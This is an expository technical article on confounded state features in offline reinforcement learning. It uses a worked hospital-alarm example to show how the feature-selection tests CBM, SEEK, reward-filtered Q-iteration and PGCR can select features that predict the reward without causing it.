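# Confounded state features in offline reinforcement learning: telling causes of reward from features that share a hidden cause with it

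## What is a confounded state feature?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions from the rewards that follow them. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past situations, actions and rewards. A confounded state feature is a column of that record that shares an unrecorded cause with the reward. Such a feature can predict the reward well without affecting it.

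In a hypothetical hospital ward, each patient has a hidden severity U, which is 0 (mild) or 1 (severe) with equal probability. A bedside monitor's alarm X is silent (0) or sounding (1) and matches U with probability 0.9. Recovery R depends only on severity, with R = 1 − U, so mild cases recover and severe cases do not. The hospital records X and R but not U.

| Severity U | Alarm X | Recovery R | Probability |
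|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

Half of the patients have a silent alarm, and they recover at a rate of 0.45 out of 0.50, or 0.9. The other half have a sounding alarm and recover at a rate of 0.05 out of 0.50, or 0.1. Suppose a nurse switches off the alarm at every bed. This doesn't change how ill the patients are, so half of them still recover. The same is true if the nurse sets off every alarm instead.

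The word "relevant" is therefore ambiguous. A feature has predictive relevance if it improves the prediction of the reward when the other recorded features and the action are already known. It has causal relevance if setting it to another value, while the rest of the system runs as usual, would change the reward. The alarm has only predictive relevance, which is the kind that the usual tests of reward relevance detect.

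### States, actions and logs

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a, not on earlier history, which is the Markov property. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Textbook theory often treats a state as an indivisible label. To ask about one feature, we need to describe the state as a list of variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and alarm, which *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) calls a factored representation.

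An offline learner works from a log that another policy produced. This behaviour or logging policy may be a physician's, a pricing team's or an earlier program's. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares the offline analyst to an econometrician with observational data, because neither can change the assignments that produced the record.

Somebody also has to decide which columns of the log make up the state. Andersen and Zhao (2025) observe in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* that most methodological work on MDPs takes the state as given. That is reasonable for chess or Go, where the board is the state. But in their application, pricing container shipments, the right choice is far from obvious.

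### Interventions, paths and colliders

A structural causal model consists of one equation for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes, together with a probability distribution over the background variables. For the ward, with N standing for a sensor fault, the model is:

- U ← 0 or 1, by a fair coin
- N ← 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0
- X ← U if N = 0, and 1 − U if N = 1
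- R ← 1 − U

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. Since X does not appear in the equation for R, P(R = 1 | do(X = 0)) and P(R = 1 | do(X = 1)) both equal 0.5, while P(R = 1 | X = 0) is 0.9. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) labels questions about conditional probabilities "seeing" and questions about interventions "doing". Reinforcement learning research mostly applies the do-operator to actions, but the operator is equally well defined for a feature.

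We can draw the equations as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. Here the graph is X ← U → R, plus N → X. A rule called d-separation gives the independences that follow from such a graph. A collider is a variable on a path where two arrowheads meet. A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z. The path X ← U → R has no collider, so conditioning on U would block it, but the log does not contain U, so the path stays open.

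The alarm is a collider on the path U → X ← N. Severity and sensor faults are independent, so a maintenance record of faults would not help predict recovery on its own. Conditioning on the alarm makes severity and faults dependent, so the record and the alarm together predict recovery perfectly. When the alarm sounds, a faulty sensor means the case is mild, and a working sensor means it is severe.

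The same thing can bias an estimate of an action's effect. In one of Andersen and Zhao's pricing examples, hidden port congestion raises the price and limits the vessel's capacity, while a hidden market trend affects both capacity and bookings. Capacity is the collider on the path price ← congestion → capacity ← trend → bookings, so the path is blocked unless the analyst includes capacity in the state. Including it creates an association between price and bookings that does not come from customers' response to the price. Under their criteria, the previous price alone is therefore an acceptable state, but the previous price together with capacity is not. Capacity is a confounded feature here because the market trend affects both it and the bookings that determine revenue.

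### Where a hidden variable can sit

**Between action and reward.** Give the ward a drug, A = 1, that does nothing, so that R is still 1 − U. Suppose that the physicians judge severity by eye and treat exactly the severe cases. In the log, no treated patient with a silent alarm recovers. If the hospital gave the drug to every patient with a silent alarm, 0.9 of them would recover, just as without it. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the two quantities side by side:

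E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

The logged data and the intervention differ only in the weights on u. For a treated patient with a silent alarm, the severe case has weight 1 in the logged data but 0.1 under the intervention. This is action confounding, which is what most authors in the field mean by "confounding" when they don't qualify the term. For example, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines unobserved confounders as missing variables that influence both the action and the resulting reward.

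**Between feature and reward.** Now let a coin decide who receives the drug, which removes the action confounding entirely. A parallel pair of formulas holds for the alarm:

E[R | x, a] = Σ_u E[R | x, a, u] P(u | x)

E[R | do(x), a] = Σ_u E[R | x, a, u] P(u)

When the alarm sounds, the first formula gives the severe case a weight of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.5. This difference does not depend on how the hospital chose its treatments. The action can also be confounded when the feature is not, or both can be confounded at once, as in the ward where physicians choose treatments by eye.

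A hidden cause can also link two state features to each other. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity, which the car does not observe, links traffic density to brightness, though neither causes the other. In the paper's "state-confounded" MDP, the reward depends only on the recorded state and the action. Suppose traffic affects the reward and brightness does not. The path is then brightness ← activity → traffic → reward, and the recorded traffic density blocks it, so brightness adds nothing to the prediction of the immediate reward once traffic is known. If the log lacks the traffic column, however, brightness helps predict the reward without causing it, like the ward's alarm. Whether a feature counts as confounded with the reward therefore depends partly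 on what else the log contains.

### What the "confounded MDP" definitions cover

The term "confounded MDP" and its variants sound general enough to include the alarm. For the most part they do not. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, motivate their model with a physician who records a patient's corticosteroid level, decides on a drug and then measures a health score. The patient's mood and socioeconomic status affect both the decision and the score, and neither reaches the database. With A for the action, R for the reward and f for an unspecified function, the model's equations are:

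- A_t ← f_A(S_t, U_t)
- R_t ← f_R(A_t, S_t, U_t)
- S_{t+1} ← f_S(A_t, S_t, U_t)

The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues uses the same structure. The hidden variable of round t affects the action, the reward and the *next* state. The current state was already set, under the influence of the hidden variable of round t − 1. A current feature and the current reward therefore share a hidden cause only if the hidden variables of successive rounds are related. Ding and colleagues describe the framework more broadly, saying that a hidden variable may influence state, action and reward at every step, but for the current state this follows from the equations only if successive hidden variables are related.

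*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) distinguishes memoryless confounders, which take a fresh value at every step, from global ones, which keep one value throughout an episode. A patient's severity over a short hospital stay is closer to the global kind. When hidden variables have memory, the recorded states generally lose the Markov property, and the data follow a partially observable MDP (POMDP), as *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) notes.

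The memoryless definition also leaves a causal direction unsettled. It draws the hidden variable from a distribution P(u | s), which, taken as a mechanism, means that the state influences the hidden variable. One could generate the ward's data this way by tossing a fair coin for the alarm, then choosing a severity that matches it with probability 0.9. The table of probabilities would be identical, but the causal account would be wrong, since it implies that switching off the alarms raises recovery to 0.9. Research on action confounding can ignore the direction because the effect of an action at a given recorded state is the same either way, but the effect of a feature depends on it.

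Other definitions limit which variables the hidden variable can affect. In a special case in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022), it confounds only the action and the next state. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) lets the logging policy depend on an unrecorded part of the state, but the reward depends only on recorded variables. *BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines two hidden influences, one linking the state to the action through the logging policy and one linking the state-action pair to the next state.

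| Model | What the hidden variable acts on | Can a current feature and the current reward share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Bareinboim | Action, reward, next state | Only if it persists between steps |
| *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* | Action, next state | Only through the next state, and only if it persists |
| Lin and colleagues | State and action; next state | No, the reward depends on the recorded state |
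| Ding and colleagues | Several features of the next state | No, the reward depends on the recorded state and action |
| POMDP | Observations, reward, possibly the logged action | Yes |

A POMDP is the natural model for the ward example. The true state is hidden, the agent receives an observation that the state generates, and the reward may depend on the hidden part. Here, severity is the hidden state and the alarm is the observation. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020) extended the evaluation of new policies from old logs to this setting, and they warn that the errors can be arbitrarily large. A modeller who writes down a POMDP has usually decided in advance which variables are mere observations, but an analyst with a log has no such labels. The alarm and the drip rate are both columns in the log, and either might be a cause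 of recovery.

### When the learner sees what the acting policy saw

Action confounding has a well-understood boundary, which Schulte and Poupart set out. Their starting point is a lemma about causal graphs. Let O be a set of recorded variables that includes every direct cause of A. Then, for any outcome Y,

P(Y | O, do(A = a)) = P(Y | O, A = a).

An intervention on A changes the model only by cutting the arrows into A. Once the values of A's direct causes are known, those arrows carry no further information, so cutting them makes no difference.

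A learner has all the causes of the actions in view when the acting policy and the learned policy work from the same observations. Schulte and Poupart call such policies observation-equivalent. An agent that learns online, by acting in the environment itself, meets this condition automatically because it chose its actions using its own observations. The argument still holds if the agent sometimes explores by picking an action at random. The random number is a hidden cause of the action but of nothing else, and a later version of their condition allows for such private noise. Since the conditional and causal probabilities agree for rewards and next states, the conditional and causal long-run values also agree, because the standard recursive equations compute them from these probabilities.

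Learning offline does not always break the equivalence either. The records of master games used in the first phase of training AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, were an offline log, but nothing on a Go board is hidden. According to Schulte and Poupart, the equivalence breaks when learning is offline, the learned policy differs from the logging policy, and the learner sees less than the logging policy did.

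They illustrate this with hockey. A player shoots if and only if he or she is healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if and only if the player is healthy and close to the goal and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2, independently. A coach whose data omit the player's health finds that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders every player who is close to the goal to shoot, the rate falls to 1/4, because half of those players are unhealthy and can't score. An athlete learning from personal experience knows his or her own health. For a healthy player close to the goal, the scoring rate is 1/2 in both the observed data and under the coach's order.

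### Why randomised actions leave features confounded

Schulte and Poupart summarise their case as "in online learning, conditional probabilities are causal". Their proof supports this for the probabilities of rewards and next states given *actions*, but the claim would be false if applied to features.

The lemma holds for any variable in the graph, so the alarm can take the place of A. The record would then have to include the alarm's direct causes, apart from private noise such as the sensor fault. This would require severity, which is missing from the record. Observation-equivalence ensures that the learner observes the causes of the actions, but not that it observes the causes of the features.

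Suppose that an online agent runs the ward and assigns the ineffective drug by coin toss. For either value of the action a, it finds

P(R = 1 | X = 0, A = a) = P(R = 1 | X = 0, do(A = a)) = 0.9,

so its estimate of the drug's effect is correct, namely zero. But P(R = 1 | do(X = 0), A = a) is still 0.5. A million more patients would make the figure of 0.9 more precise without bringing it any closer to 0.5, because it describes patients whose alarm happened to be silent. That is the right figure for predicting how such a patient will do. It is the wrong one for deciding whether to disconnect the alarms.

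The same problem can arise in the hockey example. Neither the coach nor the athlete can see the goalkeeper's health, but this doesn't distort their estimates of what a shot achieves, because health affects scoring and not the decision to shoot. If injured goalkeepers wore a visible knee bandage, an athlete learning online would correctly find that shots at bandaged goalkeepers go in more often, but bandaging a healthy goalkeeper's knee would not cause more goals.

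Ding and colleagues note that, in their driving tasks, an agent's ability to intervene does not fully eliminate confounding between dimensions of the state. Their case concerns two features rather than a feature and the reward, but the reason is the same. The agent randomises its own actions while the environment goes on generating the features as before. The exception is an action that sets the feature directly, such as switching off the alarm, because randomising that action also randomises the feature.

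## How do tests of reward relevance work, and why does a hidden cause mislead them?

Logs often have far more columns than a policy needs. In *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use intensive-care records with 47 variables per patient, and they note that analysts commonly enlarge the state further by joining measurements from several time points. Unneeded features slow learning and make its results less accurate, so researchers have devised tests meant to keep only the features relevant to the reward. Four of these tests use different methods, but all four rely on the distribution of the reward given the recorded features and the action. That distribution can be the same whether a feature causes the reward or only shares a hidden cause with it.

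### Predicting the reward with and without a feature

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, developed Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM) for simulated robots. To test feature j, CBM compares two predictions of the reward r. One uses x, which stands for all the features and the action. The other uses x_{−j}, which leaves out feature j. The comparison gives the conditional mutual information:

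CMI_j = E[ log ( p(r | x) / p(r | x_{−j}) ) ]

CMI_j is the average amount by which feature j raises the log-probability of the reward that occurred. Under the null hypothesis, the reward is independent of feature j given the other features and the action, so CMI_j is zero. If the estimate reaches a preset threshold, CBM records a causal arrow from the feature to the reward. A single neural network makes all the predictions, with a mask that hides the input being tested.

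CBM then runs the same kind of test between each feature and the next value of every other feature. It keeps the features with an arrow to the reward, plus all those that influence them through the dynamics. If the arrows are right, this is the smallest set that preserves the value of the best policy. This reduction is known as a bisimulation.

The step from statistical dependence to a causal arrow comes from an earlier method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL). In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) prove that one conditional independence test is enough to establish an arrow from one feature to the next value of another. Their theorem assumes Markov dynamics, a fully observable state and no effects between features within a time step. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the causal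 graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out. The proof adapts a time-series method that needs two tests but allows for hidden common causes. CBM inherits the assumption that the state is fully observable, which does not hold in the ward because the log omits severity.

In the CBM experiments, the researchers added 40 irrelevant features to each task, 20 computed from the robot's action and 20 drawn at random. On a block-stacking task, CBM was the only method to find the minimal set, and its policies kept their success rate when noise unlike the training data replaced the irrelevant features. With CBM's dynamics model, the selection classified 95.7% of features correctly in both block tasks, but the researchers had supplied the true causes of the reward for those runs. The figure therefore measures only the tests between features, not the test on the reward.

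### Competing against fake features

Ma and colleagues start from what a policy needs. They call a set of features G sufficient if it meets two conditions at every step:

- E[R_t | S_t, A_t] = E[R_t | S_{t,G}, A_t], so the features outside G do not change the expected reward once G and the action are known.
- S_{t+1,G} is independent of the features outside G, given S_{t,G} and A_t, so G predicts its own future without their help.

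The minimal sufficient state is the smallest such set. If the full record forms an MDP, some optimal policy uses only a sufficient set, so a learner can discard everything else.

With d features there are 2^d possible sets, too many to check one by one. The authors' algorithm, SEEK (short for sequential knockoffs), works backwards from the reward instead:

1. Divide the transitions into K interleaved groups, so that two transitions from the same patient in one group lie at least K steps apart and are nearly independent.
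2. Within each group, select the features that predict the reward.
3. Select the features that predict the next values of those already selected, and repeat until no new feature appears.
4. Keep the features that enough of the groups selected, for example half of them.

Each round of selection uses knockoffs, which are fake copies of the features. They are built so that, for a given action, swapping a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged. They carry no information about the reward beyond what the originals carry. A learning algorithm, such as a random forest, then scores the importance of each feature (Z_j) and its copy (Z̃_j), and SEEK computes the difference W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j.

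If a feature is irrelevant, its copy is just as likely to get the higher score. The number of strongly negative differences therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have strongly positive ones. For a target rate q, SEEK finds the smallest positive threshold τ for which

#{j : W_j ≤ −τ} ≤ q · #{j : W_j ≥ τ}

and selects the features with W_j ≥ τ. The null hypothesis is again that the outcome is independent of the feature, given the other features and the action. The false discovery rate is the expected share of such null features among those selected.

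Ma and colleagues prove that each round keeps this rate, or a slightly modified version of it, close to q. They assume a stationary process whose dependence on the past fades exponentially, and extra data for building the knockoffs. They also assume that features that do not influence the average reward do not influence any other aspect of the reward's distribution, such as its spread.

A small simulation shows why SEEK needs several rounds. Of 20 features, the first affects the reward and the second affects the next value of the first. The next nine depend only on their own past, and the last nine are noise. A test on the reward alone found only the first feature. A test that predicted the reward and the entire next state together kept the first eleven. SEEK correctly kept only the first two. In larger simulations, with 600 to 1,000 features, it found essentially all of the relevant features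 and almost none of the irrelevant ones.

### Filtering with a sparse regression

*Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, 2024) uses the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Its method, reward-filtered Q-iteration, works backwards from the last time step. At each step, it regresses the logged rewards on the features and discards those with coefficients below a threshold. It then uses ordinary least squares on the remaining features to estimate the Q-function, which gives the expected total future reward of each action in each state. The null hypothesis for each feature is that its coefficient in the reward equation is zero.

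This relies on the strong assumption that the features fall into two blocks, only one of which affects the reward. That block may influence the other, but not the reverse. Zhou gives the example of a moving boat whose ripples then evolve by themselves without affecting the boat. Given this structure, the reward regression finds everything a policy needs, so there is no need to search for indirect causes. The theory also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear, that the relevant coefficients are not too small and that the logged data cover the relevant features well. Zhou lists full observability and the absence of unobserved confounders among the requirements of offline reinforcement learning in general.

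Zhou tested the method on simulated data with 50 features, 10 of which mattered, and averaged over 50 repetitions. The comparison method applied a thresholded lasso directly to the Q-function. Both methods recovered the relevant features about equally well, but the comparison method also kept many irrelevant ones. In small samples, reward filtering reduced the mean squared error of the estimated Q-function by an order of magnitude.

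### Changing the state and comparing rewards

Policy-Guided Causal Representation (PGCR) looks more like an experiment, because it modifies states and observes how the reward changes. Wang, Chen and Yao (2025) designed it for recommender systems, where the state describes a user and the reward is a click or a rating, in *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation*. A pretrained "expert" policy takes an action in the original state and receives a reward. A second agent then produces a modified state, the expert repeats its action there, and the algorithm compares the two reward distributions.

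The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For a reward of 0 or 1, it equals the difference between the two success rates. The second agent receives exp(−λW₁), where λ is a positive constant, so it learns to make changes that do not affect the reward. An encoder then learns to represent the original and modified states alike, which removes the changed parts from the representation. The method has no formal null hypothesis, but it treats the changed parts as irrelevant when the distance is near zero.

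The step in the derivation that matters for confounded features is replacing P(r | do(s), a) with P(r | s, a). This is valid under the paper's model, in which the reward is a function of the recorded state and action alone, but it fails if a hidden variable affects both the state and the reward. Altering the real state would avoid the problem, but the offline tests alter states only in environments that the researchers built from recommendation datasets. An environment that predicts rewards from recorded features reproduces whatever associations the data contain.

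On KuaiRec, a dataset of video recommendations, PGCR raised the cumulative reward of DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, from 9.2 to 14.2. When randomly sampled states replaced the learned modifications, the reward was 10.4. These results support using the representation for recommendations, but they don't test whether the features it retains cause users' satisfaction.

### What the tests find in the ward

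Suppose that each patient in the ward requires one decision and that a coin toss assigns the ineffective drug, so there is no action confounding. Half of the patients recover, which gives recovery an entropy, or uncertainty, of 1 bit. Once the alarm is known, the chance of recovery is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(R | X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The alarm therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about recovery, or 0.368 nats using natural logarithms. The table compares the result each method would give on an unlimited log with the result it would give if a coin toss set the alarm.

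| Method | Quantity | Ordinary log | Alarm set by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Conditional mutual information | 0.368 nats | 0 |
| SEEK | Expected recovery, alarm silent / sounding | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Reward-filtered Q-iteration | Regression coefficient of the alarm | −0.8 | 0 |
| PGCR | W₁ between recovery with a silent and a sounding alarm | 0.8 | 0 |

The regression shows most directly where the error comes from. If the log contained severity, the coefficients would be −1 for severity and 0 for the alarm. Without severity, the alarm's coefficient becomes its own effect plus the effect of severity times the slope of severity on the alarm:

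0 + (−1) × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.8

Zhou's error bounds allow for omitted variables only when these are recorded features that the threshold wrongly discards, so the bounds don't cover a variable that was never logged.

With more data, a test is more certain to select the alarm. The usual likelihood-ratio statistic for independence is close to 2n times the mutual information in nats, where n is the number of patients. The statistic is about 74 for 100 patients and about 736 for 1,000, and a test at the 5% level rejects independence when it exceeds 3.84. Any consistent test of dependence, meaning one that detects every real dependence given enough data, will therefore select the alarm.

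A much less accurate alarm would also pass the test. The CBM researchers report a threshold of 0.02 for arrows between features. If the test on the reward used the same threshold, in nats, an alarm that matched severity only 60% of the time would barely pass, with 0.0201 nats of information.

### What false-discovery control covers

SEEK's control of false discoveries does not protect against features like the alarm. A selected feature counts as a false discovery only if it adds nothing to the prediction. The alarm improves the prediction, so it counts as a correct discovery.

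Suppose the log contains no cause of recovery, but it does contain ten monitors that respond to severity with independent errors. Each monitor adds a little information to the other nine, so with enough data SEEK would select all ten, and its false discovery rate would be 0. If we instead counted every feature that has no effect on recovery as a false discovery, the rate would be 1.

The knockoffs can't reveal this problem. The alarm's knockoff has the same relations to the other recorded features as the real alarm, but any connection it has to severity comes through those features. The real alarm responds to severity directly, so it scores higher than its knockoff, as a genuine cause of recovery would.

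The same method can identify causes when it is used to select among actions. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Where to Intervene*, use knockoffs to find which components of a complex action matter to an agent that learns online. In a synthetic task where only 4 of 54 components had any influence, an agent using this selection did about as well as one that knew the right 4 from the start. The null hypothesis is still conditional independence, but the agent chooses its own actions online, so by Schulte and Poupart's lemma conditional dependence on an action reflects a causal effect. The agent also knows the exact distribution of its actions, so it can sample perfect knockoffs. Neither advantage applies to the alarm, because its values come from the patient's illness and the sensor.

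### How one confounded feature brings in others

After selecting the features that predict the reward, CBM and SEEK both add features that predict the selected ones. Suppose a low battery can silence the next hour's alarm, and the technicians' rota determines when batteries run low. Neither affects recovery. Once the alarm is in the set, both methods add the battery level because it predicts the alarm, and then the rota because it predicts the battery level. Every arrow in this chain is correct except the last one, from the alarm to recovery. CBM therefore labels the causes of the alarm as indirect causes of recovery.

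Reward-filtered Q-iteration avoids this particular error because it doesn't search for indirect causes. It would keep the alarm but has no step that would add the rota.

Repeated measurements also produce more false positives. If two alarm readings have independent errors, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about recovery remain after one reading and 0.258 after both. The second reading therefore adds 0.211 bits of information even when the first is already in the state. An analyst who includes readings from several hours will find that the older ones look relevant too, because conditioning on one noisy sign of severity, unlike conditioning on severity itself, does not make the others redundant.

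The collider in the ward creates a different kind of false positive, because the maintenance record of sensor faults, N, predicts recovery only in combination with the alarm:

I(N; R) = 0, but I(N; R | X) = 0.469 bits.

CBM and SEEK test each feature given all the others, so with enough data both would select the fault record if the log contains the alarm column and omit the record otherwise. But repairing every sensor would leave the recovery rate at 0.5.

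Whether a linear test makes this mistake depends on how the data are coded. If the regression has separate terms for the alarm and the fault, the fault's coefficient is 0, because a fault makes recovery more likely when the alarm sounds and less likely when it is silent. Suppose instead that a monitor replaces the alarm and displays X = U + N, where U is severity and N is a calibration error, and that the reward is R = −U. Then R = N − X exactly, so the calibration error gets a coefficient of 1 even though it has no effect on the reward.

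### When the record is not Markov

Selecting the alarm is correct by SEEK's own standard. Ma and colleagues look for a state sufficient for control, and they define it through conditional expectations without mentioning interventions. With one decision per patient, the ward fits their framework and the alarm belongs in the minimal sufficient state. This does not settle whether a policy gains from seeing the alarm. Selecting a feature with CBM implies the stronger claim that the feature causes the reward, which requires the stronger assumption that the state is fully observable.

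For longer stays, hidden severity also undermines SEEK's guarantee. Suppose severity stays fixed and the alarm gives an hourly reading with independent errors. If the alarm is sounding now, the probability that it will sound in an hour is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If it was also sounding an hour ago, the probability rises to 0.89, and if it was silent an hour ago, it falls to 0.5. The earlier reading helps predict the next one even when the current one is known, so the record is not Markov. The best policy may then need earlier readings, and the proof that a sufficient set supports an optimal policy no longer applies. The assumption of fading memory also fails, because the correlation between two readings is 0.64 however many hours separate them.

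This failure can at least be visible in the data. Andersen and Zhao connect the choice of state variables to existing work on testing MDP assumptions and selecting confounders, but leave algorithms for that choice to future research. Their criteria require the state to be unconfounded and memoryless, a condition similar to the Markov property. In the ward with one decision per patient, a test of the Markov property would reveal no problem because there is no earlier history to test.

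### Evidence from sepsis records and simulations

Ma and colleagues applied SEEK to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The actions were 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was the inverse of the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. The researchers then trained a policy on the features each selection method chose, using the same offline learning algorithm for every method.

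| Selection method | Features kept | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 3 | 0.31 |
| Reward only | 2 | −0.01 |
| Lasso on the Q-function | 3 | −1.26 |
| Reward and whole next state, knockoffs | 45 | −1.96 |
| Reward and whole next state, random forest | 46 | −2.16 |
| No selection | 47 | −2.34 |

SEEK kept 3 of the 47 variables, including urine output over the past four hours and total urine output. Earlier research and clinicians had also singled out these two. The lasso on the Q-function also kept three variables, none of which SEEK had kept.

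The returns are estimates from the log, because no patient was treated under any of these policies. The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a model of future rewards to the logged transitions and uses it to predict how a new policy would perform. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked worse in ways the database does not record, the estimates suffer from action confounding. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a small state made learning easier on these data, but weak evidence about what causes recovery.

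Urine output shows how hard it can be to tell whether a feature causes reward. The SOFA score uses urine output and creatinine to grade kidney function, so a change in urine output can alter the reward by definition. A drug that increased urine output without helping the kidneys could therefore improve the SOFA score even if the patient got no better. But urine output is also a sign of how well the kidneys are working, which depends on the course of the illness. A high importance score does not distinguish between these two connections to the reward.

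Real logs rarely include a correct answer to check a selection against. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason variable selection in offline reinforcement learning remains difficult. Simulations have a ground truth, but the ones used for these methods leave out features that share a hidden cause with the reward. SEEK's irrelevant features are noise or depend only on their own past. CBM's are random numbers or functions of the robot's action, which the simulator records.

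Zhou's simulation comes closest, because its relevant block influences the irrelevant one, so irrelevant features share earlier causes with the reward. The regression can still exclude them because it contains all ten relevant features. Deleting one of those ten columns before running the filter would turn some of the irrelevant features into confounded ones. This would be an easy way to measure how often the method selects confounded features.

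### Selection by prediction in recent work

Recent papers still call features or states "causal" when they meet a predictive criterion. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal state as a summary of the observation that gives the same probabilities for the reward and the next state as the full observation does. Its method removes noise from observations before computing the summary, and it improved returns by at least 14% over the alternatives in simulated robot tasks. The definition places no condition on interventions, so the alarm would qualify as a causal state in the ward with one decision per patient.

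Clinical researchers have also begun to use language models to choose features. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) automate the design of reward functions for intensive care. They summarise each candidate feature by its mean, spread, share of missing values, and correlations with mortality and each treatment. From these summaries, a language model selects the features it rates as critical for the disease and gives a reason for each. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the features selected in enough of the runs, and ask clinicians to check the result.

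Medical knowledge from the model and the clinicians could help exclude a feature like the alarm, which would rank highly on statistics alone because it correlates so strongly with death. The paper does not compare the chosen features with known causes, so how well this works is an open question. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that the selection "isolates the causal variables required for stable learning".

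As evidence, they removed the feature selection step and measured, among other things, the correlation between a patient's total reward and a score that combines survival with stable organ function. The correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.61 for sepsis, from 0.69 to 0.65 for mechanical ventilation and from 0.60 to 0.50 for kidney replacement therapy. But a confounded feature can raise such a correlation just as a cause can. The final policies scored well above the clinicians' decisions on all three tasks, but these scores are again estimates from logged data.

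A feature chosen for the reward function, unlike one chosen only for the state, becomes a cause of the reward that the program maximises. The designed reward in this system rises when the selected features move towards healthy values. If the alarm were among them, an action that silenced it would earn a reward without making the patient any better, because the alarm has no effect on recovery.

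## Does a policy do worse for using a feature that does not cause the reward?

A policy often does better for using such a feature. A good choice of treatment depends on how ill the patient probably is, and the alarm is evidence of that whether or not it affects recovery. The policy can do worse if the alarm's accuracy changes after the log ends, or if the agent can change the alarm. Variants of the ward show when the alarm helps and when it causes these problems. In all of them, severity is hidden, the logged alarm matches it with probability 0.9, and the alarm does not itself affect recovery.

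### Predicting the reward without changing the decision

A feature has decision relevance if the best policy that sees it earns more than the best policy that does not. For a single decision, and a log in which a coin toss chose the actions, the gain from seeing the alarm is

E_X[ max_a E(R | X, a) ] − max_a E(R | a)

In the first term, the policy picks the best action for each alarm reading, while in the second it picks one action for everyone. The two terms are equal whenever the same action is best at every reading.

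Suppose that mild patients recover with probability 0.8 and severe patients with probability 0.4, and that a drug adds 0.1 in both groups.

| Alarm | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Sounding | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Expected recovery differs by 0.32 depending on the alarm, so any of the tests of reward relevance would select it. But the best policy treats everyone, and 0.70 of patients recover whether or not the policy uses the alarm. The only benefit of keeping the alarm here is that it could explain some of the variation in recovery and so make the estimate of the drug's effect less noisy.

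A drug with mixed effects shows how far apart prediction and decision can be. Let it raise a severe patient's chance of recovery by 0.3 and lower a mild patient's by 0.1. Treating everyone gains 0.10 on average. Treating only patients whose alarm sounds gains 0.13, so the alarm is worth 0.03. If the alarm matched severity with probability p instead of 0.9, the drug's average effect on patients with a silent alarm would be

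0.3(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.3 − 0.4p

This is negative only if p is above 0.75. An alarm that is right 70% of the time still predicts recovery, but it isn't accurate enough to justify withholding the drug from anyone.

### A non-cause worth keeping

Now suppose there are two treatments, one that works only in mild cases and one that works only in severe cases. The reward is 1 if the treatment matches severity and 0 otherwise. A policy that follows the alarm gets an average reward of 0.9, and a policy that ignores it gets 0.5. Removing the alarm because it does not cause recovery would therefore lower the average reward by 0.4.

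A test that considers alarm and treatment separately could miss this feature. If the logged treatments were assigned by coin toss, half of the patients recover at each alarm reading and half recover under each treatment, so a linear regression with separate terms for alarm and treatment gives both a coefficient of 0. Only the combination of the two predicts recovery, so the test needs an interaction term or a more flexible model.

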